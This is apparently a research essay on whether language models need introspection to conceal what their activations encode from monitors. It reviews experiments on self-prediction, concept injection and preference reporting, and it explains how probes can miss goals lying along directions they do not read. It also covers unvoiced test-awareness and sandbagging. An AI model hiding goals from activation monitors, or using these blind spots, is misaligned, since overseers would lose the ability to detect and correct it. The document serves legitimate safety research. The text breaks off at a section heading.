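# Does a model need introspective access to its activations to hide what they encode?

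## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms them through a long series of steps, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Researchers who suspect that a model has an undisclosed goal can look for traces of it in the activations. Some arguments about AI safety rest on a reassuring premise, here called the prerequisite claim, that a model can hide what its activations encode only if it has some way of finding out what they encode. This claim could easily be false, even though it sounds like common sense, and testing it requires more careful definitions of "hide" and "finding out".

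### Activations and the tools that read them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer, or processing stage, reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. At the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The layers in between do the model's computing, and much of what they compute never appears in the output.

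In a real model the list has thousands of entries, so it can be pictured as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) find the direction for "bread" by giving a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recording the residual stream at the prompt's last token. They then subtract the average recording from similar prompts about 99 unrelated words. This removes what the prompts have in common, and what remains is mostly about bread.

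Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. The bread prompt gives (7, 9) and the other words average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). To read how strongly a new activation h expresses bread, an inspector projects h onto v by taking the dot product:

h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ = (length of h) × (cosine of the angle between h and v)

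| Activation h | Calculation | Reading h·v |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 2.4 + 2.4 | 4.8 |
| (5, 0) | 3.0 + 0 | 3.0 |
| (4, −3) | 2.4 − 2.4 | 0 |
| (8, 0) | 4.8 + 0 | 4.8 |

The top three activations all have length 5, so their readings differ only because their angles to v differ. An activation monitor built on this reading might raise an alarm at anything above 2.5. The activations (4, 3) and (8, 0) are different states with the same reading, because the difference between them, (4, −3), is perpendicular to v. A model could encode anything along that perpendicular direction without changing the reading. The reading's usefulness also depends on how well v represents the intended concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, warns that directions found by subtraction may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one.

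In practice, a linear probe takes the same dot product with a direction that researchers fit to labeled examples, such as sentences marked moral or immoral. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, ranks the words in a model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model, on average across many contexts, to say them now or later. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary prose. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct the original activation.

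Using any of these is white-box inspection, which means examining a model's activations or weights and not only its outputs. This can reveal information a model withholds, as in an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where a model refuses to tell a user what gender it takes the user to be while its activations carry a strong signal for "female". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that safety training can suppress the expression of a goal without removing the representation behind it, and that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points to results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found unvoiced suspicion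 in 6.5%. Suppressing activations may still be possible, and the prerequisite claim is one attempt to explain what makes it difficult.

### The prerequisite claim as a conditional

The claim is that a model without introspective access to its activations cannot conceal what they encode from someone who inspects them. A model has introspective access if it can obtain information about its own activations and use or report that information.

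The prerequisite claim is that a model needs introspective access to its activations to hide what they encode. It is easy to confuse with the claim that such access helps. Lindsey suggests that models with genuine introspective awareness could learn to conceal misaligned objectives by misreporting or obfuscating their internal states. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that concealment requires introspection. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, worry about models that both monitor and manipulate their neural signals to escape oversight. Kowalski and colleagues call these two abilities "read" and "write" access. In these terms, the prerequisite claim is that a model cannot use write access to conceal anything unless it also has read access.

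One clear case of concealment without introspective access would refute the claim. Supporting it is harder. A telling experiment would be to damage a model's introspective access, leave its other abilities intact, and check whether it also became worse at concealment. Finding that models which introspect well also hide well would not be enough, since more capable models might be better at both.

The refuting case is hard to establish because someone has to show that the model lacked access. A model that reports nothing unusual about itself may still have the information, since, as Lindsey notes, a model could in principle introspect without any sign of it in its responses. Access can also be defined too broadly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that every computation in a language model operates on its internal states. A model that judges whether a film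 review is positive is using its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. If such use counted as access, every working model would have it, and the claim that hiding requires access would be trivially true.

Singh and colleagues therefore set two conditions on introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access: the model's report must depend on something about its internal state that nobody could work out from the input alone. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, gives a version that is easier to test: a model must explain itself better than another model can with the same resources and the same view of its inputs and outputs. The second condition is second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Singh and colleagues compare it to a computer program that uses the values in its memory and can also obtain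 descriptions of those values and act on them. They point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too long might detect tampering quite reliably without any second-order representation.

Lindsey's definition is similar and has four criteria. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must also influence the description through processes inside the network, so a model that infers its mood from its own previous sentences does not qualify. Finally, the model must register the state before or while describing it. If a researcher stimulates a model until it is inclined to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it could answer "I am thinking about love" only because it is inclined to say the word, without registering that inclination. Lindsey offers only indirect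 evidence that models meet this last criterion.

The claim is worth testing because hiding is hard to measure. A model that hid a goal perfectly would produce the same inspection results as a model with no goal to hide. Introspection is easier to test. For instance, researchers can plant a concept in a model's activations and ask whether it notices, which the best models in Lindsey's experiments did on only about a fifth of trials. If hiding requires introspection, then weak introspection limits how much a model can hide, and researchers can measure introspection instead of trying to measure hiding directly. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues make the same kind of argument about scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that the developers did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, they test models for two kinds of reasoning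 that they believe scheming requires. This kind of argument is sound as long as the supposed prerequisite really is required.

### Two senses of hiding

"The goal is hidden" can mean only that the inspector's reading fails to show the goal, which is a missed reading. It can also mean that the model caused this failure in order to hide the goal, which is deliberate concealment.

An inspector can overlook a goal in a model's activations even if the model has no self-knowledge and does nothing to hide it. In the two-number example, an inspector who reads along (0.6, 0.8) learns nothing about a goal that lies along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The Jacobian lens ties its readings to single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate recover between 60% and 80% of the variance in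 the activations, so they miss a good deal of what is there. They also sometimes add false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a description that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it.

If hiding means only that an inspection misses what the activations encode, the claim that hiding requires introspective access is false, and no experiment is needed to show it. The claim is worth testing only if hiding means deliberate concealment. This narrower claim covers only part of what concerns someone relying on the inspection. They want to know whether it would reveal the model's goal, and a blind spot can also leave a goal undetected. Deliberate concealment is arguably the worse problem, since a model trying to hide something might respond when the inspector changes tools, whereas a blind spot stays the same and a second tool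 may well cover it.

### Grades of self-knowledge

"Introspective access" also covers a range of things. Suppose a model is copying out a sentence about a bus while a researcher adds the bread direction to its activations. The model might know any of the following:

- that something is unusual, because its current state does not fit the text;
- what the content is, namely bread;
- where and how its activations encode that content, for example at which layers and along the direction (0.6, 0.8);
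- what the inspector's tool reads, which here is the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) and an alarm above 2.5.

It is possible to have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A model with only the rule that reacts to overlong activations would know that something is off but not what. Lindsey allows that a model's recognition of an injected thought may capture only that the thought was unusual in its context. People ordinarily know the content of their thoughts without knowing the encoding. Someone thinking about bread can say so but has no idea which of their neurons are involved. Li doubts that ordinary training will give models the kinds of self-knowledge that require localization, such as picking out the circuit responsible for an answer, but presents this as an intuition and would be happy to see it proved wrong.

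Knowledge of the inspector's tool is an odd item on the list because it isn't really self-knowledge. A model could learn about the tool from published research in its training data, without any access to its own activations.

I think the prerequisite claim is intuitive largely because people imagine a model adjusting exactly the numbers an inspector is about to read. Doing that would seem to require knowing both the encoding and the inspector's tool. Asking a model whether it notices a planted concept, and which one, doesn't test for either kind of knowledge. Anyone who argues from poor results on such questions that a model can't hide what its activations encode has to say which grade of self-knowledge hiding requires, and why.

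### Three ways a signal could come to be hidden

The answer may depend on how the hiding arises, and training is one possible cause. If training happens to favor versions of a model whose activations give an inspector a low reading, it can select weights that hide the information without the model representing the reading or the inspector. Similarly, a moth can match the bark it rests on without ever having examined its wings. It is debatable whether to call such hiding deliberate, since any purpose may belong more to the training process, or to the people who set it up, than to the model.

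A model could also follow an instruction, such as not to think about bread, or respond to feedback, such as a score computed from its activations that it is asked to lower. Ji-An and colleagues take the feedback method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a fear score derived from their brain activity and try to lower it, perhaps by imagining lovely spiders. These people know the score and what they are imagining, but not what their neurons are doing. Lindsey, who tested both models' reports and their control over their activations, cautions that such control may not require introspective awareness.

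The model could also plan to hide what its activations encode. It would have to work out that somebody may read them, decide to hide a certain goal, and choose a way to do it. The prerequisite claim is most plausible in this case, because a planner needs some idea of what there is to hide. But the model could know the goal without knowing the numbers that encode it. It would then in effect be giving itself an instruction that a person might have given it, and carrying out the plan would take no more introspective access than following that instruction.

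## Whether models know more about themselves than an observer does (2024 to 2025)

A chatbot that correctly names the company that built it has probably learned this from its training data or its instructions, so a correct answer is poor evidence of introspective access. Better evidence would be a model correctly reporting something about itself that a well-informed outsider can't. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) started a line of experiments on this idea in *Looking Inward*. They count a model as knowing a fact about itself through introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

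### Predicting one's own answers

The researchers test a model on facts about how it would respond to a prompt. For example, they ask what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions ask whether the response would be an even number, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers always ask for a property of the response, because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical framing and complete the phrase. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then run the real prompt separately and compare the response with the model's answer.

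Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior from six datasets, then tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The improvement could have come entirely from patterns in the training examples, which an outside observer could learn too. So the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior and compared the two.

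| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than an outside model did.

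The self-trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their other answers were, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect prediction would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. On a task of this kind, the average error was 8.7 points for a Llama model trained on its own behavior, 21.3 for one trained on another model's behavior and 23.0 for one with neither kind of training. However, Llama showed a clear advantage on only two of the four properties tested, and none on the other two.

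In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorized description of itself, it would have predicted the old behavior, so its predictions must have depended at least partly on whatever was producing the answers.

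The ability was limited. Models couldn't beat the guessing baseline when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5%. Training models to predict their own behavior also did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

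Song, Hu and Mahowald point to a possible flaw in such comparisons in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Two models with different training data or learning biases might each predict themselves better just because they differ. A model inclined to complete the phrase with Mount Fuji is likely to draw on the same association when answering a question about the phrase. This objection suggests an explanation for the result more than it refutes it.

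### Running the answer instead of looking at it

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with the middle layers arriving at "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the phrase, and later layers picking out the "u". Let f map a prompt x to the model's response, and let g map a response to its second character, so that the correct answer is g(f(x)). The model can already compute f, so training only has to teach it to apply g to an intermediate result. An outside model has its own function, f′, and has to use examples to learn where f differs from f′.

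This would explain most of the pattern. Fine-tuning that changes f also changes what g receives, so predictions follow the new behavior. Long responses are hard to predict because the model would have to compute many tokens before producing the first token of its answer. Extra examples help an outsider only a little if f is complicated. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiments measured only behavior and did not trace the two steps inside the network.

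People do something similar to self-simulation when asked for the second letter of the first mountain that comes to mind. They think of a mountain and spell it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call self-simulation a very specific and limited kind of introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that it can satisfy the requirement of privileged access, but they don't accept that it can satisfy their further requirement of second-order representation.

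Privileged access is defined relative to a particular observer, and the observer here had seen only examples of the model's inputs and outputs. An inspector who examines activations has the model itself and can run it to find out how it would complete the phrase, which Binder and colleagues acknowledge is the simpler method. They therefore did not show that the model has an advantage over the inspector, who is the observer that matters most for the prerequisite claim.

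### Reporting tendencies that nobody described

Running through one response may not reveal a tendency that shows up across many choices. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behavior without describing the tendency behind them. In an example quoted by Lindsey, a model trained to make risky decisions described its predisposition when choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking", though nothing in the conversation revealed that tendency.

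Lindsey takes this result to require privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues allow that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking, without any introspection. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest additions researchers can make to a model's weights, was enough to produce such descriptions. Adding a single direction to the activations reproduced the full behavioral effect.

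That finding fits both explanations. Lindsey cites a similar experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a model learned risk-seeking only through an added direction, as a sign of an introspective mechanism. But a direction that makes a model favor risky lotteries might also make it favor the word "risky". The model would then describe itself correctly because the direction affected both its choices and its words. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need self-reports too detailed to result from a general bias toward a word.

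Plunkett and colleagues asked for numerical answers. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth. Each character has five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and picks the option with the higher weighted sum. As a simplified example with two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area gets 72 − 20 = 52, and one that scores 0.4 and 0.1 gets 32 − 4 = 28, so he picks the first.

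The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The training data never stated the weights, and the models could not guess them from common sense because the weights were random. The researchers then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers also asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, in separate conversations so that the models could not look back at their choices.

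| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after practice at reporting for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between the weights a model reported and those it used after learning the preferences. Practice at reporting also improved the models' reports about preferences nobody had trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These results are much stronger evidence than a one-word self-description, but Plunkett and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the models introspect, since learning to choose by certain weights might incidentally teach a model to state them.

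Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose workings they could examine. Partway through training, Qwen3-32B's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. For a good part of its training, then, the model acted on preferences that it couldn't state. The early gap was much smaller when the researchers let the model reason in writing before answering, so what it had lacked was the ability to report its preferences immediately.

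The difference seems to depend on which layers store the preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the newer version of the model responded five to six layers earlier than the version that reported badly. A smaller, 40-layer model reported poorly when the researchers trained all its layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can state a preference only if it is stored in a layer early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for verbal report to use it.

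They also compared 32 matched pairs of models and found that those with accurate reports used more similar sets of weights for choosing and reporting. The average similarity was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for models with inaccurate reports. This counts against the idea that models always learn accurate reporting as a separate skill alongside making the choices. However, the two distributions overlap, so the measure distinguishes groups of models better than it classifies individual models.

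### The dispute over temperature

A critic could still object that some apparent introspection is just reading. The clearest case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 66% at 1.5. Temperature is applied only after the network has computed its scores, so the network has no direct access to the setting.

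Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a lightweight sense, because the report is accurate and the temperature helped cause it. They don't count Gemini's description of how it composed a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, because that report most likely came from imitating human writers.

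Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lightweight definition of introspection is too generous. Someone who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their body temperature caused the answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

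They then asked four newer models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature of sentences they had just written, and other models judged the same sentences from the text and the prompt. Models were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models were, and neither group did better than chance.

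That last detail limits what the experiment can show. Comșa and Shanahan had picked Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature than a later version's did, and Song and colleagues could no longer access it. If temperature had little effect on the newer models' sentences, nobody could have inferred it from them. The argument about the thermometer doesn't depend on these results, though. A reader could have inferred whatever Gemini inferred from its sentence about elephants. And since the network never receives the temperature, even a perfect report of it would be no evidence that a model can tell what its activations encode.

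### Who counts as an observer

Researchers who compare a model with an outside observer have to decide what the observer can see. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, assume an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts. Binder and colleagues gave their observer thousands of training examples. In *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), the observer has activations of its own, and the task is to predict whether a model will answer correctly.

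Ashuach and colleagues gave the same questions to three models of similar size and recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it answered. They then trained linear probes to predict whether one of the models would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others, the outside probes, read a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the outside probes mostly did as well as probes on the model's own activations. But the models tended to get the same questions right, agreeing about 80% of the time on facts and 75% on mathematics, so an outside probe could succeed by detecting which questions were hard for all the models.

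The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now did better than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The margin was small. In a version with a larger fourth model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 on one set of trivia questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In mathematics, probes on a model's own activations had no advantage, and on one dataset the outside probes usually did better. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they remember, while a hard math problem tends to be hard for all of them.

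This experiment shows that activations can hold information specific to one model, but the researchers extracted that information with probes, and no model reported anything. Information can be private, in the sense that other models lack it, and still be accessible to an inspector.

Later comparisons between models and outsiders have gone both ways:

- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models tried to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, using a record of their past behavior. Their predictions correlated with the truth at 0.19. An outside model with the same record reached 0.28.
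- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about 8 billion parameters learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each was matched by the other model trained on the same data.
- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by outside models that had given the same answers. Some models might have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in a family of models that produce none.

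Models therefore seem to have some privileged knowledge of their own behavior, but only in narrow cases. It appears for short answers after special training, but not in several tasks closer to ordinary use. Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024 and 2025. Binder and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did badly because it was less capable in general, so stronger models may well do better.

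### Knowing the behavior without knowing the activations

Suppose a model correctly reports that it gives noise a weight of −60 when choosing a washing machine. It has described its preference, but not how its activations encode that preference. None of the experiments on self-prediction, tendencies or preferences tested whether models could describe this encoding. Even a perfect score on them would not show that a model could hide a preference from an activation monitor if doing so required knowing the encoding. If knowing the preference is enough, the reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment suggest that models can sometimes already have the knowledge they need.

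Binder and colleagues tested whether self-prediction training made models better at some forms of concealment. The trained GPT-4o was no better at deliberately underperforming on tests, and it improved by only one percentage point at hiding messages in text. However, both tasks involve hiding things in outputs rather than in activations, and the training also failed to carry over to most other tasks.

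In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied activations more directly. In one task, they took a direction from a model's residual stream, inserted it into the input of a copy of the model, and trained the copy to describe what kind of text activates the direction. In another, they replaced part of the model's activations while it processed "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and trained a copy to predict whether and how the answer would change. On the second task, the trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same task and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B without the training.

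A model can learn to describe its activations better than some outsiders can, though it has little of this ability by default. But the advantage may have little to do with being the same model. On the first task, Llama 3 8B explained its close relative Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on most measures. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining. The advantage apparently comes from having a similar encoding, which an inspector could get by training a copy of the suspect model.

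The experiment also gave the model the direction to describe. A model hiding a goal in ordinary use would have no such help finding the relevant activations, but the early version of Qwen3-32B gives some reason to doubt that it would need to find them. That version repeatedly made choices based on its preferences while its reports about them were mostly wrong, so a network can use what its activations encode without being able to describe it.

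## Whether models notice concepts placed in their activations (October 2025)

The experiments on self-prediction compared a model's reports with its behavior. To compare reports with activations, researchers have to know what the activations encode, and normally they don't know this in enough detail. In October 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this problem by placing a known concept in a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed, a method called concept injection.

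### How a trial works

Lindsey made concept directions for 50 randomly chosen words, including "dust", "secrecy" and "amphitheaters", by the kind of subtraction already described for "bread". Injecting a concept means multiplying the difference that the subtraction gives by a chosen strength and adding the result to the residual stream at one layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × difference

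In the two-number example, the difference for bread was (3, 4). An injection at strength 2 adds (6, 8), so an activation of (5, 0) becomes (11, 8). Its reading along the bread direction rises from 3 to 13. The later layers then process the altered numbers as if the earlier layers had produced them. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread throughout each model.

In the main experiment, the model reads a message from someone who studies the internals of language models and says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and will do so on half of the trials. The person then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues while the model answers. When "constellations" was injected at strength 2, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected an injected thought and described a sudden awareness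 of constellations, specifically Orion and the Big Dipper.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, the tested model had to answer coherently, say it noticed an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. It failed if it mentioned the concept before saying it had noticed something. In one such failure, the model denied any injection, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself.

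### Why the "yes" has to come first

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Injecting "bread" into a model's activations makes it more likely to write about bread, and once the word is in the text, the model can detect from the text alone that it is out of place. If the model reports that a concept was injected before the word has appeared, it can't be relying on that clue and must be responding to something in its activations.

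Lindsey uses this rule to try to meet the requirement that the state influence the report through processes inside the network. Two other criteria for introspection are easier to match to the design. Naming the right concept makes the report accurate, and comparing trials with and without an injection shows that the report depends on the state. It is harder to show that the model registers the state before describing it, and the evidence for this comes from the yes-or-no question. A tendency to say "bread" does not answer whether anything unusual is going on, so the model apparently has to take an extra step to get from that tendency to an answer.

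For the same reason, saying yes is better evidence than naming the concept. In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out that an intervention can cause an accurate report without the report depending on the state it describes. A model could name an injected concept this way, as in the earlier example of "love". But a direction derived from text about bread has no obvious connection to being tampered with, so it's hard to see how it could produce a "yes" unless the model had registered the change.

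In a comment on their post, Derek Shiller suggests how an injected direction could lead a model to say "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected concept. He imagines a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes because the patient can then describe a vision of an aardvark. Similarly, the injected direction came from a prompt that asked the model to talk about bread, so it may encode an intention to talk about bread soon. A model that plans a few words ahead would then say "yes" because that is the easiest way to bring up bread.

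One of Lindsey's controls doesn't address this objection. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models said yes no more often than without the injections, so the injections don't make models agreeable in general. But saying yes to such a question gives a model no particular opportunity to talk about an injected concept such as bread.

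In a more relevant control, inspired by Shiller, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. If the injection had only made the model more likely to discuss bread, it could now say no and discuss bread anyway. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, close to its original rate. Shiller accepts this as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, but argues in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* that injections can disrupt a model in many ways and that nobody should be confident about what turns a "no" into a "yes". A stricter test, suggested in the discussion of Morris and Plunkett's post, would tell the model that the injected thoughts are about some other word. A bias toward talking about bread would then favor saying no.

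The grading was also slightly generous. Its instructions list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept as an acceptable answer, although a model could write that just because it had an urge to mention the concept.

### One success in five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 34%. Picking the best of many combinations also tends to inflate the rate. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) broadly replicated the basic finding in two open models.

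At low injection strengths, models usually reported nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the response. With "dust" injected, a model described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one, and with "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, but even then models noticed some concepts and missed others at the same strength. Sometimes a model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it, as when one injected with "ocean" answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

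The kind of direction mattered too. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success with every category Lindsey tried, including countries and famous people. Random directions, which correspond to no particular concept, had to be much larger before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 out of 100. Lindsey also reversed the concept directions, and at strength 4 the model noticed them about as often as the originals. For both random and reversed directions, the model named words with no discernible pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that it made these words up, but allows that it may have detected something unusual without being able to identify it.

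Other Claude models did worse than Opus 4 and 4.1, and the more capable of them did not reliably do better. Training after the initial phase of learning to predict text seems to matter a lot. Models without it claimed injections so often on control trials that none had more correct identifications than false positives. Some "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, also gave many false positives. When one of them, a version of Opus 4, wrongly claimed to detect a concept, it most often named "apple" or "elephant".

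The models also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the concept. One of these described concert halls made of "pure cognitive structure" after an injection of "amphitheaters". The experiment can check only whether the model noticed an injection and named the concept correctly, and Lindsey warns that the other details may be embellishment.

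### What a "yes" is worth

None of the production models, meaning the versions that Anthropic released to users, claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials. That is an impressive record, but it doesn't establish a false-positive rate of zero. If the true rate is p, a model has a chance of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ of getting through 100 controls without an error. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

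(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a particular side effect, and *Statistical Design Considerations for Pilot Studies* uses the same formula.

A rate of 3% sounds harmless, but it matters a great deal if injections are rare. Suppose a developer wanted to use a model's reports to find out whether anyone had tampered with its activations, and that tampering occurred in 1% of conversations. That figure is only an illustration. With 20% detection and 3% false positives, 10,000 conversations would turn out like this:

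| | Injection | No injection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,900 |
| Model reports an injection | 20 | 297 |

Of the 317 reports, 20 (about 6%) would be true. If half of all conversations contained an injection, the same detection and false-positive rates would make 87% of the reports true. The real false-positive rate may be far below 3%, and at 0.1% about two-thirds of the reports would be true even if injections were rare. But a developer would need around 3,000 control trials with no false positives to be confident that the rate is that low.

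The calculation also assumes that the model would do as well in ordinary use as in the experiment, which Lindsey gives several reasons to doubt. The main results come from very few prompts, and models don't encounter injections in training or normal use. The ability may also depend on shallow mechanisms that serve only narrow purposes. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and says that models still usually fail.

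### Telling a thought from a text

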